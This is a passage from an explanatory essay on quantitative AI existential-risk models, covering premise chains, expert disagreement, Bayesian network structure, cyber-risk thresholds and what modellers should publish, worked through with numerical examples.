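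Drawing each step separately also causes a problem when the spread comes from disagreement among experts, because it mixes different experts' answers. In the three-step example, suppose half the experts give 90% for every step and half give 10%. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of (72.9% + 0.1%) / 2 = 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% that results from mixing them.

The Analytica model seems to have the same weakness. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but in the distribution fitted to their answers, half of the hypothetical experts are below 1%. The fit treats the six answers as independent, so many of them combine one reviewer's optimism about one step with another's optimism about a different step.

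Bates's advice on how to use the spread is better supported. If the risk is either very high or very low, finding out which could be very valuable, so Bates recommends more work on questions that would tell the two apart, such as whether alignment turns out to be easy. This value-of-information argument doesn't require the 1.6%. But the distribution shows how 42 people's opinions vary, so it is evidence about the actual risk only to the extent that some of those people know what the risk is.

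### When the diagram is wrong

All the checks so far change the model's numbers but keep its structure. No range of input values will reveal a structural error, meaning that the model has the wrong variables or connections.

Pilditch, in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, argues that multiplying a chain of premises oversimplifies how they depend on one another. In the essay's toy example, it is feasible to build AGI with probability 30%, and if it is feasible, somebody builds it with probability 80%. That gives 24%. Pilditch then adds incentives as a second parent. There is a 60% chance of an incentive to build AGI. If AGI is feasible, somebody builds it with probability 90% when there is an incentive and 5% when there isn't. The result is now

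0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 16.8%.

Pilditch calls the difference a systematic error from leaving out the second parent. But the new numbers imply a 56% probability that somebody builds a feasible AGI, while the old calculation used 80%. If the first estimate had been 56%, the short chain would also have given 16.8%. Adding the parent still helps, because someone who said 80% may have been picturing a world with strong incentives, and the longer version makes that assumption explicit.

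A chain gives the right answer if each probability really is conditional on all the earlier steps, but experts can easily overlook those conditions. Suppose an accident requires a developer to miss a flaw, release the system without an outside test, and face a regulator that acts too slowly. Each of these has a 50% chance overall. Here are two possible structures:

```
Separate causes

missed flaw ---------+
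untested release ----+--> accident
slow regulator ------+

A shared cause

         +--> missed flaw ---------+
race ----+--> untested release ----+--> accident
         +--> slow regulator ------+
```

With separate causes, the accident risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. In the other diagram, there is a 50% chance of a race, which raises the probability of each failure from 20% to 80%. Each failure still has a 50% chance overall, but the accident risk is (0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2 = 26%.

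A carefully estimated chain would also give 26%. Once we know that the developer missed a flaw, a race is more likely, so the chance of an untested release rises from 50% to 68%. If the developer missed a flaw and released without testing, the chance of a slow regulator is about 76%. But an expert would have to make these adjustments mentally, and Carlsmith lists the difficulty of doing so among the possible biases in a chain. Drawing the race as a variable makes the adjustments automatic and shows what an agreement to avoid a race might achieve.

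Pilditch's own network has 11 variables, including whether the people who deploy an AI understand it and whether the system they put it into is vulnerable. It gives a 1.68% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Pilditch also chose new inputs, such as a 20% chance that the system is vulnerable by 2070, so readers cannot easily tell how much of the gap between 1.68% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from the network's structure.

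The network may also count the same doubt twice. It gives a 65% chance that building AGI is feasible and affordable and, separately, a 65% chance that a suitable design exists. Neither variable has parents, so they are independent in the network, and the chance of both is 42%. Carlsmith's first premise covers both with a single 65%.

Other critics think that chains make the risk look too small, because a catastrophe could happen in many ways and a chain describes only one. Nate Soares argues that many things have to go right for people to avoid disaster. Carlsmith accepts that the 5% is a lower bound, since a catastrophe from power-seeking AI could happen even if some premises were false. He suggests adding a percentage point or two. People may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower result.

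Carlsmith defends chains of premises on the grounds that some events require many things to happen, and a direct forecast can hide this. A shorter version with three premises also gives about 5%, although Carlsmith admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to the six-premise version. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes, however, that a list of everything that must go right tends to leave out the possibility that people muddle through without meeting all the conditions.

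With several actors, the same model usually needs both patterns. Premise 4 requires only that "some" deployed systems cause the damage, so its probability combines the risks from every developer. If five developers each have a separate 10% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Making one of them perfectly safe lowers this only to 34%, which a reader can't work out from seeing just the 41% as one step in a chain.

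Separate routes can also share steps. In the MTAIR map, most of the routes to catastrophe involve misaligned AI, so adding up their probabilities as if they were unrelated would give the wrong total. The modeller should draw the shared step once and let the routes branch from it.

### Thresholds for AI cyber risk

Readers will have more reason to inspect such models if companies or regulators act on the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system creates an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They reviewed the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and found many of them vague. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with little or moderate skill. Magic, another AI developer, has a more measurable threshold of at least a tenfold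 reduction in the cost of certain attacks.

The proposed networks would include variables for what an AI system can do, who might use it and how well the defences work. Experts would supply probabilities where there is little data, and the modeller would choose how many past cases each judgement should count as. Suppose an expert gives a type of AI-written phishing message a 30% chance of success, and the modeller counts this as 20 cases. If six out of ten attempts in a trial then succeed, the new estimate is (6 + 6) / (20 + 10) = 40%. If the modeller had counted the judgement as 200 cases, the estimate would have risen only to about 31%, so a reader needs to know both the expert's probability and the number of cases it counts as.

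Jackson and colleagues use phishing as a case study in turning descriptions of a threat into measurable variables. They propose how to build and check such models, but they don't set a definitive threshold or show that a network can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. They suggest testing whether a network matches known methods of attack, agrees with other measures of risk and predicts new incidents. They also warn that both its structure and its numbers need regular review.

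Jackson and colleagues say that Bayesian networks can produce meaningful results even when data are scarce. This is true only if the judgements that replace the data are good, and they acknowledge that experts often disagree about these threats. A network could make the disagreement easier to locate, which would improve on a phrase such as "meaningful uplift".

A threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose a regulator decides that a 10% annual chance of a major attack is too high, and a network gives a mean of 8% with a plausible range from 3% to 20%. The system passes if the rule uses the mean and fails if it uses the top of the range. No calculation can settle which rule is right or whether 10% is the right limit. Jackson and colleagues also say that society should decide what is intolerable.

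### What should a modeller publish?

A reader can run the checks in this section only if the modeller publishes enough of the model. For the running example, that would mean at least the following:

| Item | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Definitions | what counts as fast, cautious and a serious accident, and over what period |
| Full tables | all eight rows, and the probability of each choice combination |
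| Source of each number | who gave it, when, in answer to what question and with what range, or the formula that produced it |
| Assumptions that removed rows | for example, that A and B are interchangeable, with the check that supports it |
| Runnable files | the data and code that produce the 18.8% |

The exact question shows whether a row describes a choice C made for its own reasons or one that somebody imposed. The entry on removed rows is perhaps the easiest to forget. With noisy-OR, for example, experts would supply only four of the eight rows, so the published table should mark the other four as calculated.

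A modeller who revises an estimate should publish the new inputs too. Other people could build on Carlsmith's 2021 argument because it gave a number and a reason for every premise, but they can't do the same with the later revision.

Bates shared a spreadsheet, and Pilditch shared code in R, a free statistical language. The Analytica model runs in a web browser, but using it on your own computer requires Windows. Analytica's free edition can open the model and change its inputs, but the model is too large to build in that edition.

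A table with eight rows needs only a text file and a few lines of code. Someone who thinks 35% is too low for a three-way race could then replace it with 60% and see the overall risk rise from 18.8% to 25.1%. They would also find that C should no longer go fast, because caution would now lower the risk by about 20 points on average.
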